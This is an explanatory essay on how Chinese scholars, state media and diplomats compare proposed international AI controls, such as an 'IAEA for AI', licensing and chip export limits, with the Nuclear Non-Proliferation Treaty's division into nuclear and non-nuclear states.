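# Chinese comparisons of international AI control proposals with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

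## The treaty's two classes of state, China's place among them, and the AI proposals likened to it

Under the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), five recognised nuclear states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) kept their nuclear weapons, and every other member gave up the right to have any. These non-nuclear states also open their nuclear activities to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civil nuclear technology and checks that nobody diverts it to weapons. Since 2023, company heads, UN officials and researchers have proposed controls on advanced artificial intelligence that borrow from this system. Some Chinese commentators fear that such controls would divide countries as the treaty did, into a few that may hold the most powerful technology and many that may not. But China itself joined the treaty as one of the five,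 after denouncing it in 1968 and staying outside it for nearly 24 years.

### The bargain, article by article

The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs reprints all eleven articles of the treaty in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. In Article I the recognised states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help any non-nuclear state make them. No article sets a numerical limit on the weapons a recognised state may hold or build. In Article II the non-nuclear states promise never to receive nuclear weapons, make them, or seek help making them. This is a much heavier obligation because it restricts what a state does at home as well as its dealings with others.

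Article III requires only non-nuclear states to accept inspection. Each must conclude an agreement with the IAEA covering all the nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, at home or anywhere else under its control. The resulting declarations, measurements and inspections are called safeguards (the agreements come in several forms, which differ by class of state). The article also bars members of both classes from supplying a non-nuclear state with fissionable material, or with the special equipment for producing it, unless safeguards apply to the material. A non-nuclear state that refuses inspection therefore loses access to suppliers that belong to the treaty.

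In return, the non-nuclear states get Article IV, which affirms an "inalienable right" of all parties to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination". It also commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and know-how, with regard for the needs of developing areas. Article III requires that inspection avoid hampering a member's economic or technological development. Article V promised non-nuclear states cheap access to peaceful nuclear explosions, which nobody now pursues.

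The last part of the bargain is Article VI, in which every party undertakes to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. The treaty sets no deadline for this and provides no inspector to check it. A non-nuclear state that hides a kilogram of plutonium breaches a measurable duty, but a recognised nuclear state can negotiate for fifty years, keep its arsenal and still maintain that it has acted in good faith. People have argued over that for as long as the treaty has existed.

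### Why the date makes the division permanent

The treaty's division of states into two classes depends on Article IX, which defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device" before 1 January 1967. The treaty opened for signature eighteen months later, on 1 July 1968, when it was already too late for any other state to qualify.

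The treaty defines a "nuclear-weapon State" by a past event, the explosion of a nuclear device before 1967, whereas most legal categories depend on something a state can change, such as its income or conduct. India exploded a device in 1974 and has had an arsenal for decades, but it could join the treaty only as a non-nuclear state, after giving up that arsenal. South Africa dismantled its bombs and joined in 1991. Read literally, the definition also means that a recognised nuclear-weapon state would keep that status even if it scrapped its last warhead.

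Article VIII makes it nearly impossible for the members to change the date. An amendment must be approved by a majority of all parties, including all five recognised nuclear-weapon states and every party then sitting on the IAEA's Board of Governors, and ratified by the same group. Any one of the five can therefore block a change to the definition that favours it.

Article X called for a conference after 25 years to decide whether the treaty should continue indefinitely or for a fixed period. On 11 May 1995 that conference extended it indefinitely. According to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995*, the decision rested on a simple declaration that a majority supported it. The non-nuclear states thereby gave up their only scheduled chance to withhold renewal until the recognised nuclear states disarmed. Each may still withdraw on three months' notice, but withdrawing does not make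 it a recognised nuclear state.

FAS's *1995 Review and Extension Conference* (1995) records one delegation's closing protest that the extension left the treaty's "inherent imbalances intact" and allowed members to apply its provisions selectively for ever. The complaint was older than the treaty. While the text was still a draft, the Indian editor Girilal Jain argued in *Russo-American Duopoly. Implications of Non-Proliferation* that it was a new expression of both superpowers' old wish to preserve a near monopoly. He pointed out that Washington had been reluctant to sell France computers useful to its nuclear force, and that Moscow had wrecked its alliance with China rather than help it build the bomb. When the General Assembly voted in June 1968, Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against the treaty and 21 states abstained, according to the roll the IAEA printed with the treaty text.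 India and Brazil abstained, as did France, which the treaty was about to recognise as a nuclear-weapon state.

Non-nuclear states call the treaty discriminatory because they must accept inspections that nuclear states need not, because the promise they received in exchange is vague, and because nothing they do can change their status. The last objection is the hardest to answer, since the usual defence of the treaty justifies having few nuclear states but does not explain why they should always be the same five. That defence is that non-nuclear states also benefit, because each can be more confident that its neighbours are not arming. The great majority of the world's governments have judged that this benefit outweighs the drawbacks.

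The treaty's eleventh review conference ended in May 2026 without agreement, as those of 2015 and 2022 had. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, traces each deadlock to a single regional issue, most recently Iran, so it would be wrong to blame the division between the two classes of state directly. Six months later, though, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, found members still divided over all three parts of the treaty's bargain: disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

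### China's path into the treaty

China exploded its first atom bomb at 15:00 on 16 October 1964, a little over 26 months before the cutoff date later set in Article IX. The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964), issued the same day, gave the purpose as breaking the nuclear powers' monopoly and eliminating nuclear weapons. It called the partial test ban, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had signed in Moscow the year before, "a big fraud" meant to tie other countries' hands. It said of those holding the monopoly, "They have it and you don't, and so they are very haughty." It argued that once their opponents also had the bomb, blackmail would lose its force and general disarmament would become more likely. Beijing also pledged never to use nuclear weapons first and proposed a summit of all countries to discuss banning them.

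This was an argument against non-proliferation in general, and four years later Chinese officials applied it to the new treaty. The day after the General Assembly endorsed the text on 12 June 1968, the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, ran a commentary that Peking Review (1968) carried in English under a headline calling the treaty a nuclear fraud hatched jointly by Washington and Moscow. The commentator wrote that the treaty let the superpowers go on producing and stockpiling nuclear weapons without promising not to use them on states that had none, while those states lost the right to develop such weapons in self-defence and faced restrictions even on peaceful atomic energy. He cited a proverb about magistrates who may burn down houses while the common people may not light a lamp. He also called the text a "thoroughly unequal treaty", a loaded phrase in Chinese because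 "unequal treaties" is the name for the agreements that foreign powers forced on the Qing dynasty in the nineteenth century.

Part of the commentary's grievance was strategic rather than about fairness. The writer believed that American and Soviet security guarantees to India and other neighbours were meant to encircle China. He spoke throughout for the states without the bomb, and did not mention that China had possessed it since 1964 and met the treaty's own test for a recognised nuclear-weapon state.

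China's hostility lasted through the 1970s, when Beijing still regarded the treaty as a superpower conspiracy, according to the Chinese international lawyer Zhu Lijiang. In *27 years on, China is still committed to the NPT treaty*, Zhu (2019) writes that changes at home and abroad in the 1980s led the government to see the treaty as essentially good for peace and development. China joined the IAEA in 1984 and, as its Ministry of Foreign Affairs puts it, "voluntarily" placed civilian nuclear facilities under safeguards. According to the ministry's list of treaties, the agreement covering those facilities dates from September 1988 and took effect a year later.

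In August 1991 Premier Li Peng announced that China would sign the NPT in principle, to promote the complete prohibition of nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *China Agrees to Sign Global Nuclear Treaty* noted that he did not explain how signing would do this. Legislators approved the step at the end of December. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Pact Gets OK of Lawmakers* (1991) gave a more practical motive, which was Western pressure on China over its nuclear assistance to developing countries. China acceded on 9 March 1992. When France joined that August, the US Department of State's *Accession by France to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1992) noted that all five recognised nuclear-weapon states were now parties.

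China joined the treaty as a nuclear-weapon state, the class favoured by terms it had once called unequal. It had to agree not to spread nuclear weapons, but it did not have to forgo them or accept inspection of all its nuclear activities.

China appears to have kept objecting to the treaty's two classes of state after joining it. *US Hosted Dinner for NPT Nuclear Weapon States* (Burk, 1992), an American memorandum and so a second-hand account, describes a dinner in Vienna on 23 September 1992, six months after China's accession. American officials hosted diplomats from the other four recognised nuclear-weapon states to discuss the coming decision on extending the treaty. When the Russian representative pressed his Chinese counterpart to support indefinite extension, the Chinese official, visibly irritated, replied that this would continue the discrimination between the two classes, and that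 the nuclear-weapon states would have to make some movement before it could be acceptable. Susan Burk, who wrote the memorandum, linked China's reluctance to a fear of opposing most developing countries. In an oral history held by the Wilson Center (2016), a participant in the diplomacy also remembered China's views on extension as somewhat different from those of the other four.

After 1995 Chinese diplomats mostly shifted their criticism from the treaty to the way others used it. At a preparatory meeting in April 1998 the ambassador Sha Zukang spoke openly for China "as a nuclear-weapon state". Sha (1998), in *Reviewing the Non-Proliferation Treaty*, accused unnamed countries of treating the enforcement of non-proliferation as their prerogative. He said they ignored some cases and imposed sanctions in others, even where the activity was peaceful. He also argued that too much money was going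 into preventing proliferation at the expense of technical help for developing countries, and that export controls were obstructing cooperation that Article IV was supposed to guarantee.

China's official statements in 2026 keep both strands. In *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), its report to that year's review conference, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls the treaty a cornerstone and promises to uphold its authority. The Ministry also repeats the 1964 justification about breaking the nuclear monopoly and asks all nuclear-weapon states to undertake publicly not to seek permanent possession of their weapons. It rejects three-way disarmament talks with Washington and Moscow as unfair while China's arsenal remains far smaller than theirs. Elsewhere the Ministry urges countries still outside the treaty to join as non-nuclear states as soon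 as possible, which endorses the 1967 line, at least until disarmament makes it irrelevant. In *Statement by Amb. SHEN Jian of the People's Republic of China* (2026), Shen told the conference in May that double standards were eroding non-nuclear states' confidence in the treaty.

Diya Ashtakala, a critical outside analyst, sees this as calculated. In *How China uses the Non-Aligned Movement to avoid nuclear accountability* (2026), she argues that Beijing echoes the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of developing countries in which China is an observer, to shield its own build-up from scrutiny. She cites a US Defense Department estimate that China could have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. The motive is her inference, but the combination she describes does appear in the official texts. A Chinese author who brings up the NPT can therefore draw on two quite different records, China's as the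 excluded country of 1968 and its later one as a member that now wants the rules kept.

### The AI proposals

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, did most to bring the IAEA into the AI debate. In May 2023 he told the US Senate that the agency's creation was a precedent for regulating a technology, and the comparison spread quickly among experts and officials, according to the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. Later that month Altman and two colleagues wrote on OpenAI's website that the world would eventually need something like an IAEA for superintelligence, with authority to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. In June António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. By the end of that month, *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023)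 had argued against the idea, treating Altman and Guterres as its leading advocates.

An "IAEA for AI" is any international agency, modelled on the IAEA, that would inspect, license or set standards for advanced AI. Nabil, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, distinguishes Altman's idea from that of Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, who wanted a shared research centre like CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. He thinks Guterres and most other leaders had in mind an overarching governance agency. Such an agency would not have to divide states into two classes. The IAEA opened in 1957, eleven years before the NPT, and grew out of President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which offered to share civil nuclear technology. The treaty later introduced the division and gave the agency its inspection duties in non-nuclear states.

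A licence is permission that a developer must obtain before training or releasing a powerful model, and that an authority can refuse or withdraw. Altman also recommended licensing to the senators, for the United States alone. Afina and Lewis reject the nuclear model but favour a version of licensing. They point to the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, and suggest launching AI products in stages, with audits and risk assessments along the way. A national regulator that licenses companies in its own market does not lower any other state's standing. An international licensing body could, because it would decide whose developers may proceed, and the states that run it may also be home to the leading companies.

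A compute threshold is an amount of computing power above which a duty, a licence requirement or a ban applies. It usually refers to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, though some versions count hardware instead. The figures vary widely between proposals. Thresholds are attractive because large training runs need many specialised chips, which are physical objects that an inspector can count. A threshold differs in form from Article IX because it applies to a project whatever country the project is in. It would resemble Article IX if those already above the threshold could stay there while everyone else had to stay below it.

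Proposals continued to draw on the nuclear model after 2023. In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival, published a draft international agreement. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training, measured in FLOP, and verify compliance by tracking AI chips and checking how their owners use them. China would be one of the two leading powers, a very different position from that of the states the *People's Daily* claimed to speak for in 1968.

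### Two comparisons that need separating

People who compare AI with nuclear technology may be making either of two claims. The nuclear analogy is the broader claim that AI resembles nuclear technology in its power, its danger or its need for control. The treaty comparison is the narrower claim that an AI regime would repeat the NPT's division of states into the privileged and the restricted.

The published objections to the nuclear analogy are mostly technical. Afina and Lewis point out that bomb-making requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and inspectors can detect even tiny traces of either, whereas AI is software with uses everywhere. They also wrote in June 2023 that no hard evidence yet showed AI to be a catastrophic risk. Nabil adds that private firms lead AI development, and that governments which agree on little else agree that the spread of nuclear weapons is harmful, but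 have no such consensus about long-term dangers from AI. Röhrlich doubts some of these contrasts. She writes that the founders of the nuclear order were as uncertain about their technology as politicians are about AI, and that several of them thought the bomb's spread unstoppable. She adds that government negotiations, rather than physics, set the line between peaceful and dangerous uses, and that most proliferation crises have been disputes over where it lay.

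The comparison with the treaty's two classes of state does not depend on whether AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons. Someone may believe that it is, and for that reason object to leaving it with a handful of states. Someone else may find the analogy with nuclear weapons absurd and still expect export controls and licences to create a familiar division between haves and have-nots. China took the first position on nuclear weapons. Its government considered them dangerous enough to call for their complete prohibition in 1964, but its press attacked the treaty in 1968 because of which states would keep them.

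## The view that AI controls would shut out latecomers as the treaty did

The most explicit Chinese version of the treaty comparison is a single sentence in Su Ruolin and Jia Kai's 2025 article *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (roughly, "Getting past the trap of the nuclear analogy"), published in a Peking University journal. Su and Jia, both associate professors of international and public affairs at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, warn that talk of AI "proliferation" easily calls to mind the limits that the NPT put on nuclear tests by latecomers (后发国家, countries that develop later than others). They say this would give every country a stronger motive to push ahead while regulation is still immature, which would waste resources and feed arms races.

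The article answers three proposals. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, wanted to restrict the spread of the most capable models and to control AI research much as governments control nuclear technology. Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison argued in October 2023 that earlier nuclear controls could help prevent an AI arms race. Guterres called for a regulator resembling the IAEA when the UN Security Council discussed AI in July 2023. (Su and Jia write that he was drawing on Kissinger and Allison, but he spoke three months before the essay they cite.)

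The sentence about latecomers applies most directly to Kissinger and Allison's idea. Just before that sentence, Su and Jia complain that nuclear governance rested on treaties led by Washington and Moscow, including the NPT. They think copying this model would strengthen the belief that great powers should be in charge and neglect what other countries and organisations could contribute.

### How fear of a treaty could start a race

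Su and Jia compress their mechanism into a few clauses. Spelled out, it runs like this:

1. Officials and scholars describe AI risk as a problem of proliferation and propose nuclear-style controls.
2. Governments that are behind in AI remember how the NPT treated countries that had not yet tested a bomb.
3. They expect an AI treaty to sort countries in the same way, by what each has achieved when the rules are fixed.
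4. Nobody has fixed the rules yet, so a country can still improve its position.
5. Each country therefore spends heavily now, and its progress gives its rivals a reason to speed up too.

Su and Jia never write that latecomers would expect an AI treaty to classify countries by what they had already achieved, but their argument depends on that expectation. Remembering the NPT would make countries hurry only if early success seemed likely to bring a lasting exemption.

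The argument is strong because it does not depend on bad faith by those proposing controls. Bengio and Guterres may want nuclear-style controls purely for safety, but a government that hears them may still conclude that it should build as much as it can before the controls take effect. If enough governments did so, proposals meant to slow a race would speed it up.

The reference to nuclear tests is imprecise, since no NPT article limits testing itself. The 1967 cutoff is the rule that fits Su and Jia's argument, because a test before that date permanently changed a country's legal position.

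Su and Jia treat unfairness and racing as one problem, but easing one could easily make the other worse. The treaty's cutoff date had already passed when it opened for signature, so no government could rush to meet it. An AI treaty that also used a past date would remove the incentive to race but leave latecomers with the same grievance as in 1968. A future date would give them a chance to qualify but also encourage them to race.

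A latecomer could also stay outside the treaty. The Conversation's *A new nuclear arms race is accelerating* (2026) says that the NPT has 190 members and that India, Israel and Pakistan, all nuclear-armed, never joined. A government that expects to do the same with an AI treaty has less need to hurry, unless outsiders would lose access to something they cannot make themselves, such as advanced chips.

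Su and Jia name no government that has accelerated its AI programme for fear of a future treaty. Their closest example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases its models openly. They call it a typical case of how countries under a technological blockade speed up work on their own replacements, though they concede that it does not necessarily prove that China has broken through American restrictions. But DeepSeek worked under existing controls, so it does not show how governments respond to controls they only expect, which is the subject of Su and Jia's claim. Governments also have commercial and military reasons to hurry, and it would be hard to tell how much a memory of the NPT adds to them. The mechanism is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it.

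### What latecomers could lose

Su and Jia's second reason to worry about exclusion does not depend on a race. They argue that controls as strict as nuclear ones would confine technical resources and knowledge to a small group. Because AI has uses in almost every field, this would slow its spread everywhere, widen the gap between countries that have it and those that lack it, and further concentrate power. Non-nuclear states under the NPT agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons but kept, at least on paper, their right to reactors, whereas a country that lost access to advanced AI could fall behind in medicine, manufacturing and defence at the same time.

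Other Chinese scholars have documented how unequal countries' AI resources are. In *“主权人工智能”在“全球南方”的兴起及中国的合作应对* (2026), Zhang Shuyan and Chen Zhimin of Fudan University in Shanghai discuss efforts by governments in the Global South to build AI capacity under their own control ("sovereign AI"). They report that low- and middle-income countries have less than 6 per cent of the world's computing centres, and that only 32 countries had specialised AI data centres in June 2025. Africa has under 1 per cent of data-centre capacity. American companies made two-thirds of the leading language models, and Nvidia held about 95 per cent of the market for high-end training chips (a 2024 figure).

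Zhang and Chen fear that such gaps lead to dependent development, in which a country can use AI only on terms that foreign suppliers set and may withdraw. They find the same imbalance in rule-making. Representatives of companies such as Google, Microsoft and IBM held more than 60 per cent of the key posts in the working group that wrote ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. Cai Cuihong and Guan Hang (2026), in *分化的南方* ("The Divided South"), likewise argue that computing power and chips determine who can enter the field.

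These figures show why a latecomer would dread a rule that froze the present ranking, although the very unequal distribution arose without any AI treaty. A treaty modelled on the NPT would make that inequality permanent. A country short of chips today can hope to buy or make them later, but India cannot become a recognised nuclear-weapon state under the NPT whatever it builds. The racing argument applies only to some countries, because a government with almost no computing power cannot race to beat a cutoff, however much it fears one. The countries most likely to behave as Su and Jia predict have money, engineers and some access to chips, but are not yet among the leaders.

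### How often Chinese authors name the treaty

Explicit comparisons with the NPT seem to be rare. A small search of Chinese journals, state media and diplomatic statements found only Su and Jia's sentence. Others may exist, but the result gives reason to doubt that the comparison is a standard Chinese argument. Su and Jia make it as a side point in an article of more than twenty pages, which mainly argues that AI differs too much from nuclear technology to be controlled in the same way.

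More often, a Chinese author makes part of the comparison and leaves the treaty out. Jiang Tianjiao, an associate professor at the Fudan Development Institute, comes close to the full comparison in *What is nuclear order?* (2026), which describes a Cold War order in which Washington and Moscow made treaties that "set the nuclear rules for the whole world", but he is writing about nuclear order, not an agency for AI. In September 2026 Liao Fan, who directs the Institute of World Economics and Politics at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, accused a few developed economies and large platforms of using their head start to keep the profits and set the standards. Yet according to ChinaTechNews' *Treat AI Like Nukes* (2026), Liao favours nuclear-style controls under the UN, so an author can complain of monopoly without rejecting the nuclear model.

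The Global Times, a nationalist state newspaper, came closer to this view in a July 2026 editorial. It was responding to a New York Times commentary suggesting that Americans see advanced AI as something like nuclear weapons, while Chinese see it as something like nuclear energy. The English version, *‘Nuclear energy’ or ‘nuclear weapons’?* (2026), treats the metaphor as inexact but revealing. It objects most to the exclusivity of the weapons view, which "assumes that security can only be achieved through technological monopoly", and blames this thinking for American export controls on chips, tighter access to frontier models and hostility to open-source AI.

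This argument applies the reasoning of China's 1964 statement on its bomb to AI, but its target is different. The editorial attacks American policy and does not mention the NPT or any proposed international agency. It also praises how the world has handled nuclear energy, and its Chinese text lists the means as international standards, shared technology and safety supervision. The IAEA does much of this work. A reader could therefore take the editorial as an argument for an IAEA for AI, provided that the agency spread the technology as well as policing it.

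### The same complaint in official language

Chinese diplomats have complained about exclusion from AI in several forums. At the Security Council meeting of 18 July 2023, where Guterres made his proposal, China set out five principles for governing AI. *建构人工智能发展的国际规则* (Lu Chuanying, Tian Li and colleagues, 2023) lists them as ethics first, safety and controllability, fairness and benefit for all, openness and inclusiveness, and peaceful use. Two of these, fairness and openness, concern latecomers. Peaceful use is a right under the NPT, but here it reads more naturally as a restraint on military use.

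Lu and his colleagues wrote for the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, a think tank under the city's government, and their language is blunter than the principles. The English edition, *International Rules of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), accuses the United States, Britain and the Netherlands of trying to monopolise control over international AI rules. Its evidence includes American standard-setting with allies, a Dutch summit on military AI to which Russia was not invited, and a British wish to host an international AI regulator in London. The summit is a weak example, because by the paper's own account the hosts invited more than 80 countries, and China was among the 60 or so that signed the closing statement.

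The same authors were fairly comfortable with an IAEA for AI. They wrote that the agency Guterres supported might become the basic structure for future international rules, and they advised China to respond actively to his call for governance through the UN while protecting the interests of developing countries. A regulator in London did alarm them, because they were concerned with who would write the rules and where. Su and Jia feared instead a line that latecomers could not cross.

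In October 2024 China also raised the subject at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the global ban on those weapons. The Chinese delegation told the OPCW's Executive Council that developing countries wanted to develop AI on equal terms, use it peacefully and share in the knowledge. The delegation accused nobody of monopoly, but it asked the organisation to ensure equal rights, opportunities and rules in its own discussions of AI. It also cited a General Assembly resolution on AI capacity building (help for poorer countries with computing power, skills and applications) that China had proposed and 143 countries had co-sponsored.

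The delegation's 2025 statement to the Council was sharper than the previous year's. It promoted China's own plans for AI cooperation and described a workshop in Shanghai for 39 participants from 28 countries. It also said that a few countries must not be allowed to monopolise the development and governance of AI and turn it into a "rich countries' club" (富国俱乐部). The earlier statement did not make this accusation, though two speeches are weak evidence of a trend.

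The delegation used "club" to mean the rich countries, though the word is often applied to the nuclear powers. A rich countries' club is unfair, but it isn't closed in the way that Article IX of the NPT is, because poor countries can become rich and several have done so within a lifetime. Nor did China's diplomats contrast an equal arms-control treaty with an unequal one in either speech, although the setting suited that comparison, since the chemical weapons treaty bans the weapons for every member and has no privileged class.

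The *People's Daily*, which called the NPT a fraud in 1968, used similar language about AI on 16 September 2026. According to AsiaOne's *AI is not a 'monopoly of great powers', China's top newspaper says* (2026), the newspaper's commentary called for a "non-discriminatory" environment for development. The phrase echoes the NPT's Article IV, perhaps by accident. But the newspaper now wanted the United States to create this environment by working with China to manage risk, whereas in 1968 it had denounced an understanding between the two strongest powers as the source of the injustice.

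President Xi Jinping's warning in July 2026 of a "new historical injustice" in AI seems to draw on China's industrial past rather than on the NPT. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Xi Jinping warns of ‘new historical injustice’ in AI* (2026) connected it with a long-standing Chinese account of what the country suffered by falling behind in earlier technological revolutions. Chinese schoolchildren know this story of industry and national weakness far better than they know the NPT, which would explain why officials can voice the latecomer's grievance so readily without invoking the treaty.

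Su and Jia regard the non-proliferation framing as the origin of the problem, but their own government in Beijing has adopted at least some of it. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that a central government white paper referred to a need to "mitigate proliferation risks" from AI, alongside its call for governance by consensus.

### The treaty's parts and their supposed AI counterparts

A writer who claims that an AI regime would repeat the NPT has to identify an AI counterpart to each part of the treaty. No Chinese author cited above identifies all of them, but foreign writers have supplied some of the missing ones. In Pakistan, for example, The Express Tribune's *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (2026) compares Eisenhower's 1953 offer of nuclear technology with today's AI and asks whether the Global South will own AI or only rent it.

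| Part of the NPT | Supposed AI counterpart | Who draws the link |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised state | A country already at the frontier when governments fix the rules | **Implied.** Su and Jia mention only the latecomers; China's delegation speaks of "a few countries" |
| Non-nuclear state | A latecomer in AI | **Stated** by Su and Jia |
| Safeguards | Inspection of AI developers by an IAEA for AI | **Inferred by outsiders**, from the proposals of Altman and Guterres. Su and Jia do not say that only latecomers would face inspection |
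| Supplier controls | Export limits on chips, model weights and cloud computing | **Stated** by Su and Jia, who liken American chip rules of January 2025 to Cold War controls, though not to the NPT itself |
| Peaceful-use right | An equal right to develop AI and use it for civilian ends | **Implied** by China's delegation and the Global Times; The Express Tribune compares the two technologies outright |
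| Disarmament promise | A promise by leading countries to limit or give up their most powerful systems | **Inferred** from the treaty's structure alone; no Chinese source above draws it |

The lack of attention to safeguards in these comparisons is surprising, because unequal inspection is among the oldest complaints about the NPT. One reason may be that AI inspection is still hypothetical, while chip controls have been hurting Chinese companies for years. Another may be that the best-known proposals would inspect whoever builds the most powerful systems. Inspections would therefore start in California, which gives a latecomer little reason to object.

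The disarmament promise is missing for a different reason. In 1968 the *People's Daily* objected to the superpowers' stockpiles, but Chinese complaints about AI are nearly all about access: to chips, open models, training and a say in the rules. Hardly anyone who hopes to use the leading countries' best systems wants them scrapped. Those countries could therefore address much of the complaint by sharing, without giving up anything they have, which was never possible with nuclear weapons. Sharing would not satisfy a government that wants to build its own frontier systems, which is the kind of government Su and Jia expect to race.

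## The view that nuclear control is the wrong model for AI

In their main case against nuclear-style control of AI, Su and Jia argue that AI's similarities to nuclear technology are a poor guide to how each is made, what its dangers are and which institutions could manage it. They grant that the comparison has some basis, since both technologies have civil and military uses, could cause catastrophes and arrived while great powers were competing.

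Su and Jia base their argument on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's theory of national power, in which a technology shifts the balance of power only once it has spread through an economy. They note that electrification took 50 years to raise productivity. Many scholars of international relations hold instead that a state rises by mastering the leading technology of its age before its rivals do, as Britain did with steam-powered textiles. On that view AI resembles the bomb, because what matters is who gets it first. If Ding is right, controls that slow the spread of AI would destroy much of its value, which was never a worry with nuclear weapons.

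### Secret laboratories and open code

The American environmentalist Denis Hayes argued that nuclear technology would do irreparable harm if it spread freely and so needed a central authority. He thought solar power suited looser management by its users. Su and Jia argue that AI is more like solar power. Nuclear technology was developed in secret laboratories and has a few well-defined uses, whereas AI depends heavily on open-source code and nobody can specify its uses in advance.

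Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, writing from the United States, reached much the same conclusion in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They add that AI has no "excludable" input, meaning one that suppliers can withhold, as they can plutonium and enriched uranium. They also argue that the strategic value of AI rises by degrees, whereas a country either has the bomb or does not, and even a crude old bomb transforms its position.

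The NPT's cutoff worked because a country either had or had not set off a nuclear explosion before 1967. AI advances by degrees, and no such event marks a country's arrival at advanced AI, so anyone drawing a line would have to choose where to put it. Horowitz and Kahn allow one possible exception, a superintelligence that gave its creator a lasting lead, though they call the idea ambiguous and unproven. But Altman's proposed agency was meant for superintelligence, so an argument that AI in general is too useful and varied to control does not fully answer his proposal to control only the most powerful systems.

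Horowitz and Kahn describe nuclear non-proliferation as "essentially an export cartel" that lets some countries have nuclear materials for energy and denies them to others seeking weapons. They mean this as a description, though the *People's Daily* of 1968 would have meant it as an accusation. They object that a cartel fails unless its members control something outsiders cannot get elsewhere, and they show no concern for the states left out. If AI chips turned out to be easy to control, their main objection would no longer hold, but Su and Jia would still object to a system run by great powers.

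### Whether chips can play the part of uranium

AI depends on a scarce physical input, as some critics of the nuclear model admit. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) reject the nuclear model overall but compare advanced chips with enriched uranium, because nobody can train a leading AI model without such chips.

The supply of AI chips still comes from a few companies. *AI Chip Sales*, by the research group Epoch AI, covers five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) that account for the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* shows that the giant cloud companies own most of that capacity. Horowitz and Kahn themselves point out that Taiwan's TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML.

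They answer that this concentration is temporary and that, in the meantime, chips are reportedly being smuggled to China on a large scale. Chinese companies also have an incentive to make their own chips, and in 2026 they were doing so in quantity. According to figures from the market researcher IDC, relayed in AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), Nvidia had 34 per cent of China's market for data-centre AI chips in the first half of the year. Huawei had 28 per cent, after its shipments rose 86 per cent in a year to 572,000. Li (2026) reports in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Chinese chips had passed half the market by July but, just as importantly, that Nvidia still dominated frontier training.

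China's new chip supply is also concentrated. TMTPost's *华为43%，寒武11%* (2026) reports that fifteen Chinese AI chip companies were competing in 2026 for the advanced production capacity of one manufacturer, SMIC, and that Huawei had taken 43 per cent of it. An inspector would therefore have to watch two narrow supply chains instead of one, which is still manageable. However, an agreement would now have to include China, because a group of countries that excluded it could slow Chinese developers but could no longer count on stopping them. Horowitz and Kahn are therefore right about that kind of cartel, but their argument is weaker if Washington and Beijing act together.

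Su and Jia leave more room for chip controls than their conclusion suggests. They write that regulators should target the important components through which AI spreads rather than its final form, and they include integrated circuits in what AI governance must cover. They also observe that computing power became a bottleneck only with large language models, and warn that such conditions change unpredictably. That is a good reason to expect chip controls to stop working eventually, but a much weaker reason to go without them while the bottleneck lasts.

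### How far the models have spread

The critics' argument is stronger for software. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can download, run and alter it. Klyman and Piliero argue that very little can stop such a model from spreading once it is released, and that users can cheaply remove its safety limits by training it further.

How much this matters depends on how good the published models are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open model's score on a general index and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached that score. Epoch AI makes a similar comparison using its own index. Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), run their own tests.

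| Measured by | Open-weight model | Ability tested | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | General | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo (US) | General | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average of the best since January 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro (China) | General | About 8 months |
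| UK AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 (China) | Cyberattack skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 (China) | Cyberattack skills | 6 to 7 months |

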